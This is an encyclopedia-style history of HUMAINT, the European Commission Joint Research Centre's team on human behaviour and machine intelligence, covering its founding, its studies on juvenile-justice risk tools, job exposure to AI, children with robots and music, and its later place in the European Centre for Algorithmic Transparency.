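# The history of HUMAINT, the European Commission's research team on human behaviour and machine intelligence

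## What is HUMAINT, and how did the Joint Research Centre come to set it up?

HUMAINT, short for Human behaviour and Machine Intelligence, is a research team at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the in-house science service of the European Commission. Its members study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and give the Commission scientific advice on AI policy. HUMAINT began as a three-year research project in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS), a programme for exploratory work by small teams.

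The team works on systems including recommender systems (software that picks what a user sees next), facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving, according to *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, its page on Knowledge4Policy, a Commission website for scientific evidence. The Joint Research Centre now lists the original project among the CAS's past projects, but the work continues. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026), published in March, advertised for another researcher on human behaviour and machine intelligence in its algorithmic transparency unit.

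### The Centre for Advanced Studies

The JRC has sites in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Its scientists give EU policymakers independent evidence at every stage of a policy. This work follows the Commission's needs, so a topic that no policy department has taken up yet can easily go unstudied.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) created its Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS) in 2016. *Centre for Advanced Studies*, a 2020 brochure by CAS scientists, describes it as a place where outside researchers and JRC staff can explore emerging fields that "might otherwise fall outside" the JRC's usual policy support. The brochure identifies demography, big data and digital transformation as the areas where the EU's medium- and long-term problems were getting harder.

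A senior scientist with an established reputation in the field usually leads a CAS project, and the leader can be an outside expert. Some projects had two leaders for a time. A project lasts three years at most. After that the JRC may take it into its core research, as it did in 2019 with the oldest CAS project, a centre on population and migration.

Between 2016 and 2019 the CAS ran five projects: CEPAM, the population and migration centre; bigNOMICS, on forecasting the economy with big data; HUMAINT; DigiTranScope, on how digital technology changes the way societies govern themselves; and Paradigm Shift in Communication, on how public institutions and citizens talk to each other online.

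### One proposal, two projects

HUMAINT and DigiTranScope started out as a single idea. The fullest account is in the Joint Research Centre's *DigiTranScope* (2021), a brochure that the sister project's team prepared after it finished. In its long-term plan, the JRC Strategy 2030, the JRC had chosen ten topics to concentrate on so that it could anticipate future requests from policymakers. One of them was data and digital transformation, for which the JRC set up a cross-cutting project on AI and digital transformation and a more exploratory one in the CAS.

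The CAS proposal covered both how a glut of digital information "reverses the cognitive balance between humans and machines" and what digital technology does to the rules and institutions of modern societies. The JRC split these topics into two projects, HUMAINT for the first and DigiTranScope for the second.

The JRC was probably already thinking of two projects in 2016. That year it advertised for a lead scientist for the governance project, in a notice headed with the post's staff grade, *FG IV* (Joint Research Centre, 2016). The job title and description are all about governance, but the box for the hiring unit includes the line "The digital transformation - machine intelligence and human behaviour", which is HUMAINT's subject and nearly its name. Someone most likely copied the line from a matching notice for the other post, though it could also be left over from the shared proposal.

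The notice also gives the terms on which the JRC hired a CAS leader. The successful candidate would design the project's concept and methodology, put together a team of up to four scientists, find partners in Europe and beyond, and finish with findings and recommendations for policymakers. Applicants had to send a research proposal of no more than two pages. The contract was for twelve months at first, renewable up to six years, and the JRC promised that the project would be well funded. If the JRC hired for HUMAINT on similar terms, its leader had a lot of say over what the project would become.

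### Emilia Gómez and the announcement of autumn 2017

The JRC chose Emilia Gómez, an associate professor in the Music Technology Group of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, to lead HUMAINT. In October 2017, a week before the deadline for applications, she wrote to a mailing list for computational neuroscientists to recruit her team. *3 postdoc positions for a 3 years interdisciplinary project* announced that the CAS was "now launching" HUMAINT to understand how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. It offered three fully funded three-year posts in Seville, starting on 1 January 2018. With a leader and three postdocs, HUMAINT would be about the size the JRC had planned for its sister project.

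In the call, Gómez asked for postdocs with a strong background in machine learning, human behaviour or both. The areas of interest included the fairness and explainability of algorithms, neuroscience, human-computer interaction and behavioural economics. She named music and the arts, social networks, health, transport and energy as possible fields of application. The postdocs would set their own research agendas within the project's goals, one of which was to ask how far the findings should influence European regulation. Gómez also invited outside researchers to collaborate because she wanted to build a network of experts.

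Universitat Pompeu Fabra also announced the news, in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, which invited readers to an hour-long public debate on 9 November 2017, timed for the World Science Day for Peace and Development the next day. Gómez introduced the project there. The other speakers on the programme were Vladimir Estivill, on ethical decision making in robots; Carlos Castillo, on algorithmic bias; and Xavier Serra, on cultural bias in computational models.

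The same announcement links to press coverage, including a report in the newspaper *ABC* that the university dates "11/1/2017". In the usual Spanish order, with the day first, that would be 11 January, nine months before Gómez was recruiting. In the American order it is 1 November, between the October call and the debate. The November date is probably right, because it fits the sequence of events in the other documents much better. The headline is a little misleading because it describes a study that the Commission commissioned from the university, whereas in Gómez's call the JRC runs the project in Seville and the university is a close collaborator.

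Gómez, who was put in charge of HUMAINT, specialises in music information retrieval, a field in which researchers teach computers to extract musical descriptions from recordings. She says on her website that she tries to understand how people describe music and then to emulate those descriptions with AI. She earned her engineering degree at the University of Seville, studied acoustics and signal processing for music at IRCAM in Paris, and completed a doctorate at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2006 on describing the tonality of recorded music. She co-founded BMAT, a company that grew out of the Music Technology Group. Around the time HUMAINT started, she became the first woman to preside over the International Society for Music Information Retrieval.

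Music researchers had also met the problem early, because listeners were getting their music through recommendation algorithms well before most people worried about AI in hiring or in the courts. In November 2023, in *En ésta entrevista de ABC comentamos nuestro estudio reciente*, a page of posts from her blog, Gómez wrote that her career in music research had let her witness the "tremendous impact" of data-driven technology on how people learn and consume music. From there, she wrote, she could address the wider effects of such algorithms on society. She was writing in hindsight, and neither her call nor the university's announcement explains how the JRC came to pick her.

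Gómez was on leave from her post as associate professor and stayed on at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona as a guest professor, according to *Emilia Gómez*, a profile by ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish AI research institute that she advises.

The JRC's reason for choosing Seville is also undocumented. The 2016 notice for the sister project gave Ispra, in Italy, and Seville as possible sites, so the JRC evidently considered both suitable for this kind of work. By October 2017 it had chosen Seville for HUMAINT. Gómez had studied in the city, which may have influenced the choice, but nobody involved gave that as a reason.

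### When did HUMAINT begin?

HUMAINT's start can be dated to either 2017 or 2018. The DigiTranScope team wrote that the JRC established the two projects in 2017, and the call and the university's announcement, both from that autumn, support this date. But the postdoc posts started on 1 January 2018 at the earliest. Gómez still gave her university address as the contact for applicants in October 2017, and she joined the JRC in 2018, according to her biography published by CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. The public launch was in March 2018.

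These dates do not conflict. The JRC founded HUMAINT in 2017, the team was due to start work in January 2018, and it introduced itself to other researchers two months later. The sister project's dates fit this timeline. Its team described it as a three-year project that began in 2017 and finished at the end of 2020, so it must have started very late in 2017. 2017 is therefore the better founding date for HUMAINT, though the team did not do a full year of research that year.

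### The Barcelona workshop of March 2018

HUMAINT's launch event took place on 5 and 6 March 2018 at Universitat Pompeu Fabra rather than in Seville. The team was only just assembling, so it had no results to present. The organisers used the two days to decide what to study and with whom.

They had three aims, which the university set out in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*. The main one was to draw up an interdisciplinary roadmap, and the topics for it amount to a set of research questions:

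- How does human intelligence compare with machine intelligence?
- What might algorithms do to people's cognitive capabilities and to the way they make decisions?
- What evaluation and regulation will be needed?

The roadmap was an ambitious aim for two days. It was to include a short survey of existing research with pointers to the main literature, a list of challenges for the near future, and a practical way of tackling them that the participants could agree on. The other, more modest aims were to build a community of researchers who would work with HUMAINT and to find out which outside scientists were interested in joint research with the JRC.

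Besides Gómez, eight members of the university's Department of Information and Communication Technologies took part, including Castillo and Serra from the November debate. Their fields included computational neuroscience, medical technology, AI and human-computer interaction. Three former members of the department came from industry: Joan Serrà from the telecoms company Telefónica, Fabien Girardin from the data arm of the bank BBVA, and Fabien Gouyon from the music streaming service Pandora. The university was reporting on its own people, so this list makes the workshop look more local than it was.

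UnBias, a research project on bias in algorithms, also sent participants. Its *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018), written within days of the event, described a high-level group of experts from several disciplines who had come to help focus HUMAINT's programme for the next three years. It also noted that the workshop fell in a busy week for AI policy in Europe. On 7 March the Greens and their allies in the European Parliament held a hearing on the ethics of AI. On 9 March the Commission's advisory group on ethics urged work towards an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for AI and robotics, and a call went out for members of a new High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission was promising a comprehensive European approach to AI within the first half of the year.

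UnBias presented all of this, including HUMAINT, as part of one larger Commission agenda, which is a fair description of March 2018. But the JRC did not set up HUMAINT in response to that burst of activity. The proposal behind it was at least a year old by then, and the JRC had announced the project the previous autumn. The CAS was supposed to take up subjects before policymakers did, and in this case it did, though only by a few months.

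The outcome of the workshop appeared later in 2018 as a working paper with 26 authors, *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018). They were a more varied group than the university's list suggests. The university had named ten of them. The other sixteen include José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who works on how to measure intelligence in machines, the philosopher Karina Vold, the competition lawyer Heike Schweitzer and the economist Bertin Martens. Vicky Charisi and Songül Tolan are also co-authors, and both later wrote early HUMAINT studies with Gómez, Charisi on children and robots and Tolan on AI and jobs.

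## What was the project asked to study, and what did its first studies find?

HUMAINT's brief became more specific over its first three years. In the 2017 recruitment call, Gómez wrote broadly of human behaviour and the welfare of society. The organisers of the March 2018 workshop singled out cognitive capabilities and decision making. By 2020 the JRC had added socio-emotional development, which fits the work the team was then doing with children and robots.

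In its 2020 brochure on the CAS, the Joint Research Centre gave the project three goals. HUMAINT was to advance the scientific understanding of machine and human intelligence, to study how algorithms affect human behaviour (especially decision-making and cognitive and socio-emotional development), and to pass what it learned to policymakers. To keep this manageable, the team picked four areas where AI could matter a lot to society and planned to look for what they had in common:

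- decisions in criminal justice
- the tasks people do at work
- social robots and child development
- music and culture

The wording still varied after that. In the project report *HUMAINT* (January 2021), Gomez Gutierrez (Emilia Gómez's full surname), Charisi and colleagues summed up the work as understanding the impact of AI systems on human behaviour. Their summary mentioned decision making and cognitive tasks but not socio-emotional development. They also put more weight on the benefits, writing that AI helps people interpret data and find knowledge hidden in it, and that it may also change how they think and decide.

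Medicine was a fifth topic for a while. Gómez's slides for the project's 2020 winter school, *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour*, list it alongside the other four and include a review of 582 publications and product descriptions on AI in healthcare. The winter school was part of a yearly series HUMAINT ran on the ethical, legal, social and economic impact of AI. Much of Gómez's session dealt with working across disciplines. She had participants fill in a sheet on the disciplines in their own research, and warned that differences in vocabulary, methods and quality standards make such work hard.

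### The first team

The best guide to the first team is the list of seven authors on the 2021 report, although an author list is not quite a staff list. Gómez came from music information retrieval. The other authors' fields have to be pieced together from their papers, most of which appear in a list of HUMAINT publications kept by AI Watch, the Commission's observatory of AI:

- Vasiliki (Vicky) Charisi studied how children interact with robots.
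- Songül Tolan worked on the fairness of algorithms and the economics of AI.
- Marius Miron worked on machine learning, both in criminal justice and in music.
- Fernando Martínez-Plumed worked on measuring what AI systems can do.
- Marina Escobar-Planas worked on conversational agents for children.
- Gemma Amran's field is undocumented.

In early 2020 Gómez also counted eight associated external fellows, and she named partners at universities in Seville, Valencia and Cambridge and at the Honda Research Institute.

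The team wanted its research to be interdisciplinary, collaborative and reproducible, with open data and code. It published the data and code for its studies of juvenile justice and jobs. Data from the robot study are available only on request, which is understandable since the researchers filmed children.

### Juvenile justice in Catalonia

Courts and prison services have long used structured questionnaires to judge whether an offender is likely to commit another crime. Machine learning could do this more cheaply and perhaps more accurately. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) tested this by comparing machine learning with the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), a questionnaire already used in Catalonia.

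With SAVRY, a professional rates a young person as low, moderate or high on 24 risk factors. For history of violence, for example, no earlier violent acts counts as low, one or two as moderate, and three or more as high. The professional also notes whether six protective factors are present, then uses judgement to give an overall rating rather than calculating it from the total.

The researchers started with all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile justice system in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The comparison uses only the 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY. The outcome was whether they had reoffended by the end of 2015.

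Tolan and colleagues trained seven kinds of machine learning model on different sets of information. They scored each model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Method | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| SAVRY total, without machine learning | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall rating | 0.66 |
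| Best model using SAVRY data only | 0.66 |
| Best model using demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Best model using both | 0.71 |

Machine learning did only slightly better, and the gain came from the demographics and criminal history. Given only the SAVRY data, the best models did no better than the professionals. The researchers also cite reviews of studies elsewhere, in which SAVRY typically scores about 0.71.

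Among people who did not reoffend, the machine learning models wrongly labelled foreigners high-risk at almost twice the rate of Spanish nationals. The researchers also compared how often each group was wrongly labelled low-risk and how often it was labelled high-risk overall. On all three measures, the models treated the two groups less equally than SAVRY did.

Tolan and colleagues concluded that SAVRY is "in general fair", which is a bit generous. The SAVRY total gave fairly similar results for Latin Americans and Spanish nationals, but its results for young people from the Maghreb fell outside the researchers' own limits, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The professionals' overall ratings were further outside those limits on most measures. The limits come from US practice and have no legal force in Catalonia.

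The models did this mostly because the groups reoffended at different rates: 46% of foreigners against 32% of Spanish nationals, and 40% of males against 20% of females. A model trained to predict reoffending reflects these differences. SAVRY mostly doesn't, since foreigners scored only about one point higher on average on a scale where the highest total was 40. When groups reoffend at different rates, it is also mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to meet several of the usual definitions of fairness at once.

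Deleting nationality from the data isn't enough to make the models fair, because other facts about a person correlate with nationality. The models that used only SAVRY data did not include nationality and still treated Maghrebi youths worse. Miron and Tolan led a follow-up, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020). The team tried methods to counter both the different reoffending rates and the influence of group membership, but none guaranteed fair outcomes.

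The 855 young people had a higher risk of violence than the full group, so the results may not apply to everyone. The researchers counted rearrests as reoffending, so if the police watch some minorities more closely, the data overstate those groups' reoffending rates. SAVRY was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it to judge the risk of violence and help plan treatment, whereas the outcome here was apparently rearrest for any offence.

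The paper won the best paper award at that year's International Conference on AI and Law, according to *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, a post on Miron's website. Research on the subject continues. *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui, 2026) surveyed attempts to combine AI with structured questionnaires like SAVRY.

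The study was only a first step toward answering HUMAINT's question, because it compared algorithms with professionals but did not look at what professionals do when an algorithm advises them. Gómez listed designing good cooperation between the two as a later stage, and the publication list includes a 2022 user study of people making such predictions with an algorithm's help.

### AI and jobs

The study of jobs has a similar gap. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) ranked 119 occupations by how exposed they were to the kinds of AI that researchers were then working on, but they did not observe anyone using AI at work.

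Matching jobs to AI directly is awkward, because tests of AI look nothing like jobs. Nobody plays Go for an office, but a program that plays it well has to plan, and planning is useful in offices. The researchers therefore put a layer of cognitive abilities between the two. The method has five steps:

1. **Describe the jobs.** They listed 59 tasks, such as lifting people, writing emails or negotiating, and gave every occupation a score from 0 to 1 for each. The scores came from two surveys of workers and O*NET, a US database of occupations.
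2. **Link tasks to abilities.** Six annotators went through 14 abilities, including visual processing, communication, navigation and planning, and marked those that each task absolutely requires. They did this twice, discussing the results in between. An ability counted if at least two of them had marked it.
3. **Weight the abilities in each job.** For each occupation, the researchers added up the scores of the tasks that need a given ability. They first averaged over groups of similar tasks, so that a kind of task with many survey questions would not count for more. They then scaled the weights so that they sum to 1.
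4. **Measure AI research.** Specialists marked which of the 14 abilities each of 328 AI benchmarks (standard tests) requires. The researchers then estimated how much attention each benchmark was getting from its share of mentions in AITopics, an online archive of AI news and papers.
5. **Combine the two.** They multiplied each ability's weight in a job by the intensity of AI research on that ability, and added up the results.

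An occupation's exposure is the sum of *w* × *a* over the 14 abilities, where *w* is the ability's weight in the job and *a* is the research intensity. The researchers then turned these sums into a ranking from 0 to 1.

One typical task of general office clerks is writing letters and emails. All six annotators marked this as requiring communication as well as comprehension and expression, and nobody marked any other ability. For calculating prices or budgets, all six marked quantitative reasoning. Memory and awareness of one's own limits got one vote each, but an ability needed two votes to count. Across all their tasks, clerks rely heavily on abilities for handling ideas and relatively little on emotional control or social interaction. Clerks scored 0.798, 25th of the 119 occupations, because AI researchers were paying a lot of attention to abilities that clerks rely on heavily, such as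 comprehension, quantitative reasoning and searching through information. The score reflects this research activity, so it does not mean that AI could do 80% of a clerk's job.

Scaling each job's weights to sum to 1 matters because it gives an ability less weight in a job that also depends on others. A surgeon and a person who screens offensive images both depend on vision, but the surgeon also has to use their hands. Vision therefore gets a smaller weight in the surgeon's job, which AI that can only see would change less than the screener's.

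Electrotechnology engineers ranked first for exposure to AI, and doctors ranked 35th, with a score of 0.714. Cleaners ranked fourth from the bottom, at 0.034, because their work depends on handling physical objects, an area with less AI research. Overall, better-paid occupations were more exposed. This was notable in 2021 because earlier waves of automation had mainly affected jobs in the middle of the pay scale. The researchers added that exposure does not mean replacement, and they thought AI would probably mostly help people in exposed jobs.

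The ranking is reasonably reliable for clerks but much less so for train drivers. When the researchers shifted the annotators' marks up or down by one standard deviation, the score for clerks stayed between 0.66 and 0.86, while the score for train drivers ranged from 0.25 to 0.97. The scores also agree only loosely with three other published measures of exposure to AI, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.46.

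The measure of research attention looks like the least reliable part of the study. Of all 328 benchmarks, the game of Go has by far the highest score, and DRIVE, a set of retina images, ranks above ImageNet, the image collection that helped launch modern AI. The search probably picked up "go" and "drive" as ordinary English words. The researchers checked their counts against Google searches for the same benchmarks, but the correlation was only 0.43. It rose to 0.68 when they left out benchmarks that hardly anyone had searched for.

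The ranking is now out of date. It uses research intensity from 2018, and most of the benchmarks behind it test one narrow skill, such as reading handwritten digits or answering questions about a short passage, whereas a single model can now write, program, interpret images and carry out long pieces of office work. The researchers found low exposure for social abilities partly because they lacked benchmarks for them, so that finding is probably the most outdated. They did anticipate that large language models might come to affect communication and comprehension, and they designed the method so that others could update it with new benchmarks.

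The short version that Tolan, Pesole and colleagues published in 2022 describes the same 328 benchmarks, so it was not such an update. AI Watch's publication list, which runs to 2024, includes no newer edition.

### Children solving a puzzle with a robot

Charisi's study was the one in which the team watched people interact with a machine. It examined whether a robot helps children more by taking turns with them or by waiting until they ask.

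*Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (Charisi, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 20 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. The children played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *d* discs takes at least 2^*d* − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and seven need 127.

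Each child had four sessions within a week. They played alone in the first, with a small tabletop robot called Haru in the next two, and alone again in the last. For ten children, Haru took turns with the child, commenting on each move the child made and suggesting the best next one. The other ten played by themselves and could ask Haru for a suggestion by speaking or pressing a button. Haru did not talk, and showed its suggestions with lights. A hidden researcher operated it, as the team had explained to the children beforehand.

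The researchers measured performance by extra moves. If a child took *L* moves and the minimum was *O*, the score was (*L* − *O*) / *O*. A perfect solution scored 0, and a child who took twice as many moves as necessary scored 1.

The turn-taking group played almost perfectly while Haru was there, as one would expect with a robot supplying the best move every other turn. In the last session, without it, they did significantly worse than the children who had been free to ask (*p* = 0.038). For example, an eight-year-old whom the researchers call Sophie solved the five-disc puzzle in the fewest possible moves when taking turns with Haru, but alone she went wrong at four of the eight points where the right move looks like a step backwards.

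The children who could ask for help generally used the option sensibly. Younger children, who worked on easier puzzles, asked more often. A ten-year-old, the only child to solve a seven-disc puzzle in these sessions, never asked for help.

This result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The children chose how many discs to attempt, so the groups were not solving the same puzzles in the last session. With five discs the on-demand group did much better, averaging 1.0 against 3.5 (lower is better), but each figure comes from two attempts. With six discs it did worse, at 2.55 against 1.78. Six of the ten children in the on-demand group also missed the first session, so it is hard to know whether the group was better at the puzzle to begin with. Across both groups, the children did not improve significantly between the first session and the last (*p* = 0.286).

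Practice could also explain the result, more simply than the value of asking for help, because children in the on-demand group made more moves of their own during the robot sessions. Charisi and colleagues called their results initial indications and planned a larger study with a robot that works without a hidden operator. The project's next experiment with children examined how they come to trust a robot.

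### Music and culture

The music research was closest to Gómez's own field and covered both making music and recommending it. Gómez and Miron worked with a computer scientist, a lawyer and a composer to study who owns a folk tune generated by a neural network. They concluded that ownership may depend on how the system works and on what its developer, trainer and user each contributed. Gómez also worried that software that keeps recommending similar songs could narrow what people hear. She and Lorenzo Porcaro, a doctoral student in Barcelona, compared four collections of playlists from radio, streaming services and individual users. The radio playlists were more varied than the ones people had made for themselves, though all the collections leaned heavily towards Western music.

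## How did a three-year project become a permanent team?

The JRC moved HUMAINT from the CAS to its Digital Economy Unit in about 2021, and then to a new unit for algorithmic transparency, probably in early 2023. The JRC does not seem to have announced either move, so the best evidence is in job adverts and speaker biographies.

### AI Watch

Before the first move, HUMAINT was already working for AI Watch, the observatory through which the Commission follows the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. In spring 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Joint Research Centre was looking for a researcher on the fairness and transparency of machine learning. The results would help AI Watch gather evidence for "a possible regulatory framework for AI", according to the centre's *Open postdoctoral position at HUMAINT team* (2020).

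Gómez also helped run the observatory. ELLIS Alicante lists her as AI Watch's scientific coordinator and HUMAINT's principal investigator, in a profile written when the AI Act was still a recent proposal. She was probably involved earlier, since she told Universitat Pompeu Fabra while she was at the CAS that the observatory would monitor progress in AI and study the ethical, legal, economic and social challenges it raised. HUMAINT studied largely the same questions.

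AI Watch probably helped HUMAINT continue past its original three years by giving the exploratory project's findings a regular use inside the Commission. This is a guess, because the JRC's reasons for keeping the team are undocumented.

### Out of the Centre for Advanced Studies

HUMAINT's three years in the CAS were due to end around the beginning of 2021, and the team's project report came out that January. Three documents help to date what happened next:

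- In a biography for a 2021 conference, the OECD's *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, Gómez still leads HUMAINT at the CAS.
- The Brussels School of Governance advertised for a doctoral researcher, with proposals due by 15 December 2021, and named as one of its partners "the HUMAINT project of the Digital Economy Unit".
- After Gómez gave a talk in Jaén in March 2022, the university there introduced her as a permanent JRC researcher and area leader who coordinated the HUMAINT team, in Universidad de Jaén's *Ya puedes ver la conferencia de Emilia Gómez* (2022).

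HUMAINT had therefore joined the Digital Economy Unit by December 2021. The OECD biography doesn't narrow the date down much, since speakers often reuse old biographies. The JRC writes on Knowledge4Policy that the team originated in the CAS and is "now well-established", but gives no date.

HUMAINT fit well in the Digital Economy Unit because the unit studied how digital technologies, data and online platforms affect the economy and society. In 2022 the unit began hiring for a centre to help the Commission enforce a new law on online platforms, and this centre would play a major part in HUMAINT's future.

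### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and it came into force on 16 November 2022. It sets rules for online services in general and stricter ones for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These very large services must:

- assess the risks they pose to society, including through the algorithms that recommend, rank and remove content
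- reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the algorithms
- submit to an independent audit

The risks include illegal content and disinformation. Platforms must also look specifically at online gender-based violence and harm to children, including their mental health, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*. The news site Innovation Origins gave the example of a heartbroken teenager who watches a few sad videos, gets more and more of them from the algorithm, and becomes depressed.

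If a platform says it has fixed a problem like this, someone has to test the recommender system to check the claim. The European Commission itself supervises the very large services, but it had little experience of inspecting algorithms. In a 2022 vacancy notice, it wrote that the law needed "cutting-edge competence within the regulators". It created the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) to provide this.

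### From unit B.6 to unit T.3

The notice was for a research post in unit B.6, the Digital Economy Unit, then headed by Carlos Torrecilla Salinas. The Commission planned to set up ECAT in the second half of 2022, with staff in Seville, Ispra and Brussels. The new researcher would study platforms' algorithms, with attention to fairness, transparency, human oversight and effects on society, which was very close to what HUMAINT already did. In the same recruitment round, the Commission offered five inspection posts in a parallel notice, compared with one for research.

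ECAT was put in Seville partly because AI research was already under way there. Mikel Landabaso, then the JRC director responsible for the centre, credited the Digital Economy Unit's work, according to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters* (late 2022). Alberto Pena Fernández, who became head of ECAT, told Periódico Avenida in 2023 that scientists in Seville had been analysing AI for quite some time and that the local authorities wanted to develop a technology hub. Neither man mentioned HUMAINT by name.

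At the end of 2022 ECAT was still in Landabaso's Directorate for Growth and Innovation, but the JRC planned to move it to a new digital directorate the following year. The new Directorate of Digital Transformation and Data was in place by early 2023, when the European Commission's *Call for applications* advertised a JRC post in the Digital Economy Unit, which was now part of it.

The earliest record of the Algorithmic Transparency unit, T.3, is *Protection of your personal data*, a privacy statement for the mailing list of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). In it, the European Commission names T.3 as the unit responsible for subscribers' data. On its *Documents* page, ECAT dates the statement 1 March 2023. T.3 did not replace the Digital Economy Unit, which, according to AI Watch, organised an event in November 2023.

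The Commission inaugurated ECAT in Seville on 18 April 2023, as Agence Europe's *European Commission to inaugurate European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on Tuesday* (2023) had announced the day before. Later that month the Commission named the first 19 very large platforms and search engines. Pena Fernández took over as head of unit on 1 May.

It's less clear when HUMAINT moved to T.3. It probably happened in early 2023, when the JRC was setting up the new unit, but it could have been as late as spring 2024. By April 2024 Gómez was writing on her website that the team was part of ECAT. A year later she was a team leader in the Algorithmic Transparency Unit, according to the Joint Research Centre's *A musical approach to AI regulation* (2025). The clearest evidence of the move is a jobs site's copy of the 2026 vacancy notice, Magnet.me's *FGIV* (2026), which calls the team "HUMAINT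 – T3" and places it in that unit.

### How HUMAINT, ECAT and DG CONNECT divide the work

HUMAINT is a research team, ECAT is a centre with enforcement tasks, and T.3 is the administrative unit for both. In practice, the three overlap. Gómez counts HUMAINT as part of ECAT, Pena Fernández treats ECAT and T.3 as the same, and ECAT has its own research programme.

The job adverts show the difference most clearly. In March 2026 the Joint Research Centre wanted a HUMAINT researcher who could evaluate AI systems, including recommender systems and general-purpose AI models, in support of EU policy on AI. It has also advertised for a data scientist to join a team that combines technology and "regulatory enforcement" under the DSA, according to EU Bubble Jobs' *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*. As well as working for the platform regulators, HUMAINT works closely with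 the Commission's research and innovation department.

DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, does the regulatory work under the DSA. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) describe supervision and enforcement as the Commission's exclusive role, to which ECAT contributes expertise. DG CONNECT also has its own technical staff. In June 2023 it finished reorganising its DSA work into three units, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). One supervises the very large services, one handles coordination and relations with member states, and the third provides technological and economic expertise.

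Pena Fernández explained in 2023 how a case would work. A platform has four months to submit its risk assessment. ECAT's staff analyse it and, if necessary, ask to examine the algorithms. If they find something wrong, they build a case using scientific methods and present it to the authorities. DG CONNECT can also send ECAT requests, according to *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*, a FedScoop article from around the end of 2024.

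DG CONNECT pays the JRC for this help. Until the end of 2023, the money came from the EU budget. Since 2024 it has come from fees that the very large services pay for their own supervision. ECAT received €7 million in 2024, according to the Commission's 2025 cost report, but only €1 million in 2025, according to the 2026 edition.

The Commission did not explain the drop. At the Commission's average staff costs, including overheads, €7 million would run a centre of ECAT's size for about a year, while €1 million would pay for about eight contract staff. ECAT does not seem to have shrunk to match, so these payments are a poor guide to its total budget.

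### How many people work there?

In November 2022 the Commission was planning a team of 30 experts for ECAT. It had already found ten, all AI Watch researchers in Seville who were due to join in January 2023. The JRC advertised about twenty posts for the rest of the team, including jobs for data experts and for people to design and audit algorithms. Some of the ten may well have come from HUMAINT, given Gómez's role at AI Watch, but their names are undocumented.

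ECAT grew slightly larger than planned. It had 35 full-time staff when FedScoop visited and 37 in May 2025, according to Pena Fernández's slides, *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas* (2025). The figure of 37 is the most recent available and covers all of T.3 at all three sites, so it presumably includes HUMAINT, for which there is no separate figure.

DG CONNECT's DSA enforcement team grew much faster, from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 that December. In 2025 the Commission counted the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on its main supervisory tasks under the DSA.

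HUMAINT has continued to recruit in small numbers. In summer 2023 it was looking for specialists in trustworthy algorithmic systems, with a deadline of 3 September. Brolpito (2023) wrote in a mailing-list message that there were two posts. The March 2026 notice was for one researcher in Seville, focusing on AI evaluation and the protection of minors.

That post was at staff grade FG IV. In 2016, the JRC had offered the leader of HUMAINT's sister project a contract at the same grade, limited to six years. If the terms are still similar, some of HUMAINT's researchers are on temporary contracts, although the team itself is permanent.

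Gómez is the only member whose place in the team is well documented from the start until at least 2025. It's harder to say who else joined or left. For example, Isabelle Hupont Torres, a specialist in facial analysis, was a scientific officer at the JRC in Seville from 2021 to 2025 and then joined the Spanish science minister's cabinet, according to her *CV*. She may have belonged to HUMAINT, since the team works on facial processing, but her job at the JRC doesn't prove it.

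More staff could come from the Spanish government, which promised in July 2025 to cooperate more closely with the JRC in Seville on algorithmic transparency. This could include joint research and exchanges of specialist staff, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno refuerza la cooperación con la Comisión Europea* (2025), but the minister did not say how many people would be involved.

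### Doubts about capacity and research

In 2022 a Commission official told Innovation Origins that hiring experts would not be a problem, because the jobs had "high social relevance". FedScoop later found that recruitment was often difficult because private companies pay so much more. ECAT still passed its hiring target of 30, but the Commission acknowledged in its cost reports that its wider DSA recruitment ran late in both 2024 and 2025.

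The investigations were slow too. *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the Commission was trying to hire 60 more people for its DSA enforcement unit and had not finished any of the investigations it had opened since December 2023. Saying it had finished none is a little harsh, since it had made TikTok's commitments in one case legally binding in August 2024. The delays also reflect more on DG CONNECT, which runs the cases, than on ECAT.

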